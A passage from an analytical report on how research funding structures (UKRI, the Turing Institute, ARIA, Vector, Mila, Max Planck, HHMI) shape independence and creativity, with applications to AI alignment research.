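The small fall in the first row is partly bookkeeping, because UKRI will move some university funding into other buckets from 2027. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, argues that curiosity-driven research is safe in "scope as well as scale", and points out that the budget for applicants' own ideas rises from £737 million to £815 million in the first year, an increase of about 11 percent before inflation. Over the next three years, though, UKRI plans to add only 6 percent, which would roughly keep pace with inflation of 2 percent a year.

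In a diagram, UKRI (2026) puts curiosity-driven research at 50.6 percent of spending in 2026/27, excluding the fourth bucket. Its share of the whole budget is just under 40 percent.

The effect on the computer scientist is clearer. EPSRC's annual budget for applicants' own ideas, which has to cover all of engineering and the physical sciences, rises from £292 million to £295 million by 2029/30, while the AI budget within the government priorities bucket rises from £143 million to £397 million. She would be sensible to apply there, but her work would have to fit a programme with set objectives. UKRI also hopes to attract an average of £3 from outside funders for every £1 it spends in that bucket, and a study likely to find faults in commercial AI systems may have trouble attracting them.

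Analysts at Wonkhe, a higher education news site, described the new settlement as "funding that follows a government's plan". None of this breaches the Haldane principle, since no minister has picked a proposal, but it makes ministers' steering harder to see. UKRI says the new allocations are not directly comparable with earlier budgets, and the Act requires the minister to publish a council's share only if her grant conditions set one.

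### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is publicly funded but has its own board of trustees. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, wrote to the board's chair, Douglas Gurr. Kyle wanted defence and security at the core of the institute's work and suggested that it overhaul its leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He also wrote that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

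Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding unless it did more defence research. On 15 August the institute agreed to "step up" that work (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, presented this as a duty at a "time of national need", according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI*.

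By mid-September Innes had resigned and Kyle had left the science post in a cabinet reshuffle, but the institute kept its new direction, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the institute had dropped 78 projects. Some of them might have ended anyway.

Kyle did not need his power of direction for this because he was writing to the institute, not to UKRI. He chose a subject for the whole institute and left it to decide which projects to cancel. Who made that decision matters little to a researcher whose project ended as a result.

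What Kyle did can be defended, since the institute already had many critics, some of whom wanted to close it, and an elected government can reasonably have a view on what a national AI institute is for. In November 2025 the government told the House of Lords that he had been "proposing a set of changes" (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). But if the staff's allegation is right, the trustees were not really free to reject them.

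A year later, a midterm review found "positive progress" towards better value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). That is good news about how the institute is run, but it doesn't show whether the country needed its other research more.

A German minister would have found this harder because the Max Planck institutes share one grant and one Senate, whereas the Turing Institute had to answer Kyle on its own.

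### Jodrell Bank

In 2026 a prime minister intervened to save research that a council had decided to stop funding. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, the part of UKRI that pays for telescopes and large physics facilities, had to cut its annual spending by £162 million by 2029/30 because of rising costs. On 27 July it listed the projects it would stop funding. One was e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes run from the Jodrell Bank observatory near Manchester. The network received £2.8 million a year (Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026)).

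Ministers had a chance to see the plan before researchers did. A witness for the funders told MPs, in evidence published by Parliament, that after UKRI's board had considered the options, the plan would go "up to Ministers and the Department" before any announcement. The new science minister had been in office for six days when the cuts became public.

On 1 September Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that there "must be a way to save Jodrell Bank" and promised to find it. He called it a heritage asset as well as a research asset (Times Higher Education, *Burnham vows to save Jodrell Bank research following outcry*, 2026). Nine days later a government spokeswoman told the Lords that the council's funding for e-MERLIN would end in March 2028 as planned (Hansard, *Jodrell Bank Observatory*, 2026). In October the University of Manchester was looking for other funding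 (Times Higher Education, *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge*, 2026).

The two statements are compatible if the government saves the site with money from somewhere else, or saves it mainly as a monument. An astronomer who blogs as telescoper raised this possibility in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*. The post also makes a more serious objection, that if the council has to keep e-MERLIN within the same total budget, it will cut something else that may be just as good scientifically but has less political support. The blogger had earlier written that political intervention at the highest level saved e-MERLIN during the council's previous financial crisis, in 2009.

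Many astronomers wanted the prime minister to step in, which is awkward for anyone who defends the Haldane principle automatically. The astronomers could answer that the council had little choice, because ministers had set the budget that forced its decision. That is a fair complaint about the total budget, but it doesn't justify choosing between telescopes on the basis of a prime minister's school trip to Jodrell Bank, which Burnham mentioned in his answer.

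### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

Britain also has a public funder that relies much less on panels, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament created it outside UKRI, through a separate act in 2022, to back ambitious research with a high risk of failure. ARIA hires programme directors for a few years at a time, and each proposes a field, designs a programme and chooses which teams to fund.

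ARIA is closer to the Harnack principle than anything at UKRI, because it selects a person first and then trusts that person's judgement. The computer scientist would have to convince one programme director, who could back an idea that a panel would reject as too risky. But an ARIA director mostly funds other people's laboratories and leaves after a few years, while a Max Planck director may have two decades and a department of her own. ARIA therefore suits a bold project better than a line of research that needs 15 years.

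ARIA is also open to political influence. The government's page on the science minister, *Chris McDonald MP*, lists both ARIA and UKRI among his responsibilities. A programme director's freedom depends on the government continuing to fund ARIA.

### What the law adds

The 2017 Act makes the crudest kind of interference harder. A minister who wanted to stop the computer scientist's grant after reviewers had approved it would have to give UKRI a direction or attach a condition to its money. Officials would know about it. Section 102 does not itself require the minister to publish a direction, but an applicant who found out about one could ask a court to decide whether the minister had properly considered the Haldane principle. The minister might win, but would have to defend the decision in public.

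A government can avoid that trouble by acting before proposals are reviewed. In September 2026 the Conservatives, now in opposition, said that the Haldane principle would not stop them from cutting off "bizarre" research. Their science spokeswoman wanted clearer priorities for UKRI and tighter rules on which projects get money (Times Higher Education's *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026)). The Conservatives are probably right about the law. If the minister excludes a whole subject in advance, reviewers can still evaluate every remaining proposal, and the excluded researchers have no individual decision to challenge.

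For those earlier choices, the convention restrains ministers mostly through the threat of embarrassment. Researchers, journalists and opposition politicians can cite it against a minister, and a minister who expects public criticism may leave a council alone. This only protects research that people will publicly defend. The public rallied to a famous telescope within weeks, and the protest drew a prime minister into the council's decision. A small group studying an obscure fault in AI systems could not count on the same attention if its subject were dropped from the next list of priorities.

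## Industry money in public AI institutes: Vector, Mila and Tübingen

A research group that loses its public funding can turn to companies, which have plenty to offer in AI. The Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montreal, both national AI institutes in Canada, are separate non-profit organisations that get most of their income from governments and a little under a quarter from companies. Some of those companies develop the kind of AI systems that the institutes' researchers test. In Tübingen, in southern Germany, a Max Planck institute with a block grant works alongside companies in a regional research cluster.

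### How Canada pays for AI research

Canada's federal government announced its Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in the 2017 budget, according to its *Grants and Contributions*. The research money goes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR provides long-term funding for AI professors at Vector, Mila and a third institute, Amii in Edmonton, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. These professors, known as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, each receive research money for a renewable five-year term. As under the Harnack principle, the money supports a person rather than a single project, but the professors stay at their universities.

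The federal innovation ministry also pays the institutes directly to help businesses use AI. It expects Mila to use its grant to teach the employees of partner organisations to develop, adopt or sell AI technologies. Ontario and Quebec fund the institutes in their own provinces.

On 27 February 2026 Quebec announced C$36 million for Mila. The province had earlier pledged up to C$80 million over five years from 2018, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*. In the announcement, published by Mila (2026), economy minister Jean Boulet called AI research, training and skilled staff "essential to create wealth" but also wanted AI to develop ethically and responsibly.

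Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). Its C$2.3 billion in spending includes C$130 million to commercialise research and C$50 million for Canada's AI safety institute (Swensrude, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, 2026). University Affairs reports that the number of CIFAR chairs will rise from 143 to nearly 200, while Swensrude puts the increase at about 70.

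These governments want economic growth from the institutes as well as research. Ministers and corporate sponsors both want the institutes to help companies adopt AI, so public money does less to balance corporate influence than one might expect.

### Income and spending

The table shows Vector's income in the year to 31 March 2025, calculated from the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*.

| Source of income | C$ million | Share |
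|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 14.1 | 38% |
| Ontario | 8.1 | 22% |
| Industry partners | 9.1 | 25% |
| Investment income | 2.2 | 6% |
| Other | 3.3 | 9% |
| Total | 36.9 | 100% |

Vector spent C$15.5 million on technology adoption and business acceleration and C$12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships. The second figure understates the research because universities employ the professors, but much of the institute's own work serves companies, start-ups and hospitals.

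Vector could probably afford to lose a sponsor. It held C$46.7 million in cash and short-term investments, more than a year's spending and about five times what industry partners paid that year. But it ran a deficit of C$5.9 million, mostly from spending on a new computing programme, so its reserves are shrinking.

Mila's revenue in 2024-25 was C$57.2 million. Government grants appear to have supplied 62.5 percent of it (about C$35.8 million) and industry contracts 22.5 percent (about C$12.9 million), according to Mila. The Investigative Journalism Foundation lists C$21.2 million in government funding for Mila in a federal registration from July 2025, almost all of it from CIFAR, the federal innovation ministry and Quebec's economy ministry. This total is well below the grant figure in Mila's accounts, perhaps because the two cover different periods or kinds of grant.

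### Boards and sponsors

Mila's board has eleven members, of whom six hold senior university posts and four work for companies: two insurers, the technology firm CGI and the start-up Airudi. The chair, Pierre Boivin, is chancellor of McGill University and vice-chair of the board at Claridge, an investment firm (Mila's *Board of Directors*). No member is listed as holding a government post or working for a developer of frontier models.

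The board shares its most important scientific appointment, that of scientific director, with the researchers. The board and Mila's scientific council chose the committee that selected the current director, Hugo Larochelle, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Larochelle previously led Google's AI research lab in Montreal.

Vector's board also has eleven members. Its chair, Ed Clark, used to run TD Bank, one of Vector's nine top-tier sponsors. The others are four more banks, the retailer Loblaw, the information company Thomson Reuters, Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*. Google develops language models, so it has an obvious reason to care whether a study embarrasses their developers. Banks have little reason to care about that, and mainly want trained staff and help with their own software.

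Sponsors get training, joint projects and help with recruitment. In 2025-26 Vector trained 5,343 people from industry and ran 17 collaborative projects with sponsors. It also began searching for senior AI specialists on sponsors' behalf and filled 38 percent of the posts they brought to it.

Mila's *Leading in a New Era* reports 176 partner organisations and 382 projects and other engagements in 2024-25. Mila also encourages researchers to found companies, and has set up a C$100 million fund for this with the investment firm Inovia Capital. In an earlier attempt, Mila's founder Yoshua Bengio and colleagues started Element AI in 2016, and the Californian company ServiceNow bought it four years later, according to The Logic.

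### How a sponsor could influence research

Suppose the computer scientist who studies why language models give false answers works at Vector. Sponsors pay partly for joint projects, so a sponsor could openly choose customer service as the subject of one. It is much harder to establish whether the sponsor's presence also discourages her from studying something else. She is a university professor, so losing a sponsor would hurt the institute's budget more than her own position.

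Public computing makes the computer scientist less dependent on companies. Vector has launched a cluster called Killarney, which it says tripled its computing capacity in a year, and Mila has opened another with Université Laval and a Quebec computing organisation. Mila's cluster is due to have 75 servers, enough for many experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. Mila is also planning a C$250 million research hub with two private companies, 5C and Hypertec. The computer scientist still needs the developer's consent to get the weights of a closed model. The claim that companies use this dependence to discourage research at Vector or Mila is only a suspicion.

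Some Vector researchers also work for companies or receive awards from them. Sanja Fidler, a co-founder of Vector, holds a CIFAR chair and a post at the University of Toronto and is also a vice president of AI research at NVIDIA. Xiaoxiao Li, another Vector professor, received awards from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA in 2025, and a second from Amazon in 2026. Vector reports these ties publicly. They don't show that either scientist has changed a result, and students may learn a lot from someone who knows how a large company builds its models. But Fidler's job at NVIDIA would make her a poor choice to judge a study of its products.

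Students may have more to lose than professors. More than 100 of Mila's students completed industry internships in 2024-25, and companies advertised 1,870 jobs through Vector's recruitment site the following year. A doctoral student who hopes to work for Google might avoid a project that could embarrass the company, even if nobody there knows the student, though this would be difficult to prove.

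Limits on publication depend on contracts. A sponsor may want time to file a patent, ownership of the software, or the right to keep its data confidential. The institutes' annual reports do not include these contracts, so they do not show who owns the results of a joint project. According to Vector's report, companies are turning from patents to trade secrets. This could make publication harder to negotiate, because a patent application eventually makes an invention public and a trade secret does not.

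There is also some evidence that sponsors do not silence criticism. While Google was a top-tier sponsor, Vector's engineers built a test of fairness and empathy and reported biases in nearly all the leading AI models they examined. They also published the code and results of a wider comparison of 11 models. But testing how a model answers questions requires little from its developer. A study of how a company's training methods produced deceptive behaviour would test the institute's independence more.

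### What studies of industry funding have found

The largest recent study of company-funded AI papers is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). It measures their number and influence using 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with a focus on 2018 to 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas identified funders from the acknowledgements recorded in the Scopus database, checking the more frequent names by hand and using software to find rarer variants of company names. By this count, companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022.

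The study's categories are less precise than its title suggests. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so its count could include banks as well as Google. It treated papers that acknowledged no funder as unfunded, probably including some written by companies' own employees. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, because the database did not cover it.

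| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. These percentages match the h-index divided by the number of papers, a calculation that favours small groups. If a group doubled in size and its new papers were cited as often as the old ones, its h-index would rise but not double, so the percentage would fall. The medians are a fairer comparison, and company-funded papers are still well ahead on them.

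However, funding type explains only about 2 percent of the variance in citations between individual papers. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 and wrongly gives the share of variance as 13.3 percent. The correlation has to be squared to get that share.

The finding on insularity is weaker still. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more often than papers in all three groups cited company-funded work on average. But the other two groups favoured their own papers even more strongly, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three on this measure. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months on average.

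None of this shows that company money biases results. Citations measure attention, and companies may fund researchers who are already prominent. Researchers also cite tools they use, such as PyTorch, the machine-learning software created at Meta. Detecting bias would require comparing how company-funded and independent teams answer the same question, such as whether a particular model deceives its users, and looking for studies that were never published.

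Company-funded research seems slightly more concentrated in a few subjects. In company-funded papers, 77 percent of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 percent for unfunded papers. Language processing and computer vision together accounted for 58 percent of company-funded papers. Companies may be steering researchers towards these two subjects, or funding people who already work on them.

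Gnewuch and Ruas summarise an earlier study that is closer to alignment research. It found that 59 percent of papers in top journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Because one such author was enough, the figure gives little indication of how strongly the companies influenced the work, but it does show how hard it would be to find reviewers without ties for such papers.

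### The case for sponsors

A researcher who works only with public data may miss faults that matter in practice. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers can show her mistakes that no laboratory test would have produced. Mila worked with Densitas, a Halifax company, on breast cancer screening. Such projects need medical images and people who know how clinics use them. Company engineers can also explain unpublished training methods, if their employers allow it.

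The governments that provide most of the funding care about jobs. Of Vector's applied interns from 2024-25, 95 percent now have jobs, all in Canada. The sponsors may not have created those jobs, since AI graduates were in demand anyway, but the figure helps to explain why ministers welcome corporate partners.

Industry ties have not prevented influential research either. The Government of Canada ranks the CIFAR chairs third in the world for impact per researcher, behind Google and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The ministry that published this ranking also funds the institutes, so it has a reason to present them favourably. High impact also does not show that research is independent of industry, since Google ranks first.

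These benefits are a stronger reason to take money from a bank or a hospital supplier than from a company whose models the institute tests. Vector would still have eight top-tier sponsors if it gave up Google's sponsorship, but it could lose Google's expertise along with the fee.

Bengio chose a separate organisation for some of his safety research. He stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025, and in June he launched LawZero, a non-profit incubated at Mila, to build safer AI in a setting where safety comes before commercial pressure. This sets LawZero apart mainly from AI companies rather than from Mila, which remains its operating partner. But Mila treats LawZero as a special project and leaves LawZero's spending, about C$2.6 million in 2024-25, out of the main charts in its accounts.

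### A Max Planck institute among companies

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems works beside companies in Cyber Valley, an AI research cluster around Tübingen and Stuttgart. Its directors have an advantage over their counterparts at the Canadian institutes, because the Max Planck Society's basic grant pays for their departments. A director who refused a company's money could continue her research. If she accepted it, the society's leaders should at least know.

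The basic grant does not stop a nearby company from hiring a director's postdocs or offering the director a part-time job, so such jobs need their own checks. The scientific advisory board could ask whether a company was shaping a department's work, but the public would not learn the answer.

A company that won over one Max Planck director could also influence more research than by winning over one Vector professor. A Max Planck institute has only a few directors, each in charge of a whole department. Vector has 57 faculty members, most of whom run their own groups at different universities, so if one avoids a question, a colleague with no ties to the company can pursue it.

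## Does long-term autonomous funding produce better research?

Secure funding makes a Max Planck director less dependent on sponsors. Its effect on the quality of her research is harder to judge, because the society gives such funding only to scientists with outstanding records, who would probably have done good work elsewhere too.

### Funding or selection

Suppose an institute hires ten scientists who would each publish three highly cited papers a year if they stayed on ordinary project grants. Other scientists in their field average one. With long-term funding and a free choice of subject, the ten publish 3.5 each. Anyone who compares the institute with the rest of the field will find a gap of 2.5 papers, but most of it has nothing to do with the funding:

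observed gap (2.5) = funding effect (0.5) + selection effect (2.0)

The funding effect is the difference between what the ten publish at the institute and what they would have published without its funding. The selection effect is the difference between what they would have published anyway and what everyone else publishes. Even if the funding had no effect, the institute would still look three times as productive as the field because of selection.

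Nobody can observe what the ten would have done on project grants, so economists compare them with similar scientists who did not get the institute's money. If those scientists publish 2.8 papers each, the gap shrinks to 0.7 papers, which is much closer to the true effect of 0.5 but still too high.

A government should care about the difference. If the ten came from universities in the same country and nobody equally good replaced them, the country gains five highly cited papers a year rather than 25. If they came from abroad, it gains 35, though the world still gains only five.

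The Max Planck Society's count of 31 Nobel laureates has the same problem. Fritz Haber won his prize for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, which he did in Karlsruhe before his Berlin institute opened. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard did most of her prize-winning work on fruit flies at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, before she became a Max Planck director. These prizes show that the society and its predecessor were good at recognising talent. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann are better evidence for the institutes themselves, because they developed their method of measuring currents through single channels in cell membranes at a Max Planck institute in Göttingen, though neither was a director at the time.

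A fairer count would include only work that began after a director's appointment and divide it by the total number of years all directors served. It would also need a comparison group, probably scientists who turned down an offer from the society, since its committees had judged them good enough too.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The strongest evidence on long-term funding comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder.

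HHMI chooses people rather than projects. Its investigators stay at their universities, where they usually lead 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians. HHMI typically appoints them for five years and renews most of them at least once. At renewal, an investigator submits only her five best papers and a short plan, and if HHMI does not renew her appointment, it keeps funding her for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project, and reviewers often wanted preliminary results before supporting it.

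Azoulay and his co-authors open their paper with the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who proposed three projects to the NIH in 1980. The reviewers advised him to drop the riskiest, which was to develop a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that project anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. The case illustrates how cautious reviewers can be, but Capecchi did the work on an NIH grant, so he had more freedom in practice than the formal rules suggested. Scientists who took similar risks and lost their funding are also less likely to tell their stories.

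The comparison covers 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI's list of runners-up was not available, so the control group consists of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint them, taking into account highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory, NIH funding, gender, career age and type of laboratory, among other things. They then left out four investigators whose records were too good for any prize winner to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment.

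The main analysis gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. Each prize winner's weight was proportional to p/(1 − p), where p was their estimated probability of appointment, so someone with a 50 percent chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10 percent chance. The analysis then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in talent between the groups.

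The table converts the estimates into percentages. Each figure is one method's estimate of how many more papers of that kind HHMI investigators published because of their appointment.

| Papers, by citations | Ignoring selection | Change over time, unweighted | Change over time, weighted (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25 percent | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5 percent | 108% | 34% | 55% |
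| Top 1 percent | 162% | 44% | 97% |
| Bottom 25 percent | 20% | 21% | 17% |

Ignoring selection would raise the estimated effect on the most cited 1 percent of papers from 97 to 162 percent. The preferred estimate of 97 percent is still imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 23 to 215 percent implied by its standard error. But with every method, the effect is largest for the most cited papers. The estimates for the bottom quarter are too uncertain to show any effect.

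Because few papers by such successful scientists end up in the bottom quarter, Azoulay and colleagues also counted "flops", papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointments. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records and other characteristics, HHMI investigators had about 35 percent more flops. This suggests that they took more risks, since simply picking better scientists should not have produced more failures. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on successes, however, because the averages before adjustment were almost identical, at about 3.5 flops per scientist in both groups.

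The investigators also changed research topics more than the prize winners did. The keywords on their papers from before and after the appointments overlapped about 10 percent less. NIH reviewers gave the investigators' grant applications worse scores, perhaps because the ideas were less conventional or because the investigators put less effort into proposals they didn't need.

HHMI investigators also had more money than NIH-funded scientists, so the study cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of a larger budget. Per dollar, HHMI investigators published no more papers. HHMI's panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues add that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that HHMI's detailed feedback takes up a lot of elite reviewers' time.

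The HHMI results are good evidence for patient funding that a scientist can eventually lose, but weaker evidence for the Max Planck model, in which funding lasts until retirement. HHMI dropped 15.5 percent of its investigators after the first term and 28 percent of the rest after the second, so only about 61 of every 100 would pass both reviews. The number of papers an investigator had published mattered little at the first review, which was lenient, but a great deal at the second. A Max Planck director has much less to fear, since even a clearly negative review normally reduces her budget by no more than a quarter.

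HHMI investigators' output pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment, so a Max Planck advisory board that visits a department within three years of its start may come too early to see any benefit.

### Block grants and competition

In Japan, professors have traditionally received a small block grant and also competed for project grants, so researchers can compare the two kinds of funding within one country. For *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh surveyed scientists about the project behind one of their papers from 2001 to 2006 and analysed 1,399 replies from assistant, associate and full professors. They called a project competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the scientists' own institutions.

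They measured a paper's novelty by the pairs of journals in its reference list. A study of animal sleep that cites a neuroscience journal and a robotics journal would score high if few other papers cited both. For two journals i and j, the measure starts from

commonness = (N<sub>ij</sub> × N) / (N<sub>i</sub> × N<sub>j</sub>)

where N<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times the two journals appear together in that year's papers, N<sub>i</sub> and N<sub>j</sub> are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. A value of 1 means that the pair is as common as chance would predict. A paper's score depends on its rarer pairs. This picks up unusual combinations, but an unusual combination can also be a bad idea.

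Competitively funded papers were on average 0.35 points more novel than block-funded ones (about a sixth of a standard deviation), the opposite of what many critics of project grants would have expected. But they were less novel among assistant professors, by about 0.34 points, and among women, by about 0.55 points. The result for women is uncertain because they led only 5 percent of the papers and the difference was not statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding.

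Wang and colleagues also tried to find out whether review panels chose novel ideas or whether the money changed the research, by comparing projects that went to plan with projects that changed course. The results suggest that panels picked novel ideas from senior scientists but were less open to them from junior scientists, and that junior scientists became more cautious after they won funding. Wang and colleagues admit that this test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

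A Japanese professor's block grant was about $25,000 a year for a whole research unit, so the study is limited evidence about a Max Planck department with a budget in the millions. It still raises the question of who should have secure money, because such money seemed to help junior researchers most in Japan, while the Max Planck model gives it to directors and leaves most junior researchers on fixed-term contracts.

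Comparisons between countries are less favourable to competition. Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, measured how much each country's output of highly cited papers grew for each percentage increase in funding, which avoids some of the problems caused by countries recording research spending differently. In ScienceNordic's *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, they report that differences in funding explained nearly 70 percent of the variation in highly cited output among 17 countries. Countries that relied heavily on competitive grants, such as Britain and Finland, gained less from extra money than countries with more institutional funding, such as the Netherlands and Spain.

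Seventeen countries are too few to separate the effect of competition from the effects of other differences between them, and a country that starts with few top papers may find it easier to increase that number quickly. Sandström and Van den Besselaar call their data far from perfect, and the journal published a correction to the study in 2024. CPB (2014), a Dutch government institute for economic analysis, similarly found that more fixed funding was associated with more papers and citations, but warned that this did not show that the funding caused the increase.

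The Japanese and international results can both be right. A panel may pick the more novel proposals it receives even if the system as a whole wastes researchers' time and discourages them from proposing anything risky. The studies also measure different things, and a novel paper is not necessarily highly cited.

HHMI is also highly competitive, but its investigators compete mainly on their past work. Sandström and Van den Besselaar found that the most efficient countries combined high institutional funding with regular evaluation of past work. Both findings support judging results afterwards over approving plans in advance, and the Max Planck Society's advisory boards are supposed to work this way too.

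In the international comparison, however, countries whose universities had more control over matters such as staffing and governance tended to get less from extra funding (a correlation of about −0.58). Sandström and Van den Besselaar suspect that autonomous universities give managers more power at the expense of researchers. The manager of a Max Planck department is a scientist, which probably helps, but a group leader whose director rejects her idea is in much the same position as a professor whose university rejects one.

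### Small groups and large departments

In *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (2009), Heinze, Shapira and colleagues started from successful research and worked backwards. They collected more than 400 nominations from 185 experts in nanotechnology and human genetics, added prize winners, and selected 20 highly creative achievements. They then conducted 44 interviews with the scientists involved and others who knew the work.

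The groups typically had six to eight researchers, including students, and sometimes only two or three. Small size was highly influential in 15 of the 20 cases and had some influence in four more. Funding that did not depend on outside grants was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven more. One group leader said that "field-hopping" was bad for grant income because it took five years to build credibility in a new field.

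Heinze and colleagues studied only successes, so they cannot show how many small groups with flexible funding achieved nothing. An older UNESCO study, which they summarise, is more representative because it covered more than 1,200 research groups in six countries. It found that output per person dropped markedly once a group had more than four to six members, especially in the natural sciences at universities. Larger groups could maintain their output per person if they had a coherent programme and a leader who spent a lot of time on research.

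Max Planck departments are often far larger. At the society's largest institute, in Göttingen, they average about 77 people, including technical and administrative staff. A director could not work closely with all of them. But a department can contain many small groups. The creative groups that Heinze and colleagues studied usually belonged to large organisations with varied skills and good equipment. One scientist described meeting useful people while walking through the physics and biology faculties to the electron microscope.

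A large department can offer the same advantages if its group leaders are free to choose their own problems. Half of the 20 achievements came from early-career scientists, whose leaders had typically given them a lot of freedom. In a Max Planck department, that freedom depends largely on the director.

Success can make a group less creative. Several of the groups grew considerably after their breakthrough, and Heinze and colleagues think this growth brought more hierarchy and left leaders less time for research. The Max Planck Society creates similar growth when it finds someone who has done outstanding work, perhaps with six people, and gives her a department of 50.

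### How much depends on one person

The Harnack principle assumes that a few scientists matter much more than the rest. Economists have tested this by studying what happened after the sudden loss of leading scientists. The Nazi dismissals of 1933 provide a useful test because they did not depend on a university department's quality.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost excellent colleagues in their own department did not become less productive. An earlier version of the paper reports that professors depended on good co-authors rather than on colleagues in their department, but that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students.

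The departments as a whole still suffered. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage, because stars attract other good scientists.

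Émigrés had a similar effect on the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention* that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the fields of émigré chemists, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new researchers entering those fields. Inventors who already worked in them did not become more productive.

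*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) found that after 112 leading life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a leading scientist died, people who had never worked with that scientist published more in the same field. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader in the field.

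These studies support the society's care in choosing directors, since an outstanding scientist contributes her own work and attracts other good researchers. They give much less support to putting dozens of researchers under her authority. The 2019 study also supports closing a department when its director retires, because a successor from the same school might keep outsiders away for another 20 years.

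### From biomedicine to AI

Most of this evidence comes from biology, chemistry and physics, and some of it is almost a century old. An alignment institute would probably benefit from some of the same things, such as careful appointments, small groups and freedom to change direction. Freedom to change direction may matter more in AI because the systems under study change so quickly, but for the same reason, waiting four or five years for results could do more harm.

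The finding that people matter more than equipment may not apply to alignment research. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that economists have usually treated equipment as uniform and replaceable, and that this is true of basic laboratory equipment, which anyone can buy. Frontier model weights, by contrast, are not for sale, so a brilliant alignment researcher without access to them might achieve less than an ordinary one at the company that owns them.

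Citations are also a poor measure of alignment research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with company funding attract more of them. A careful study showing that a safety method doesn't work could prevent serious harm without being cited often, and it might count as a flop by the standard Azoulay and colleagues used. Scientists would have to read the work to judge it.

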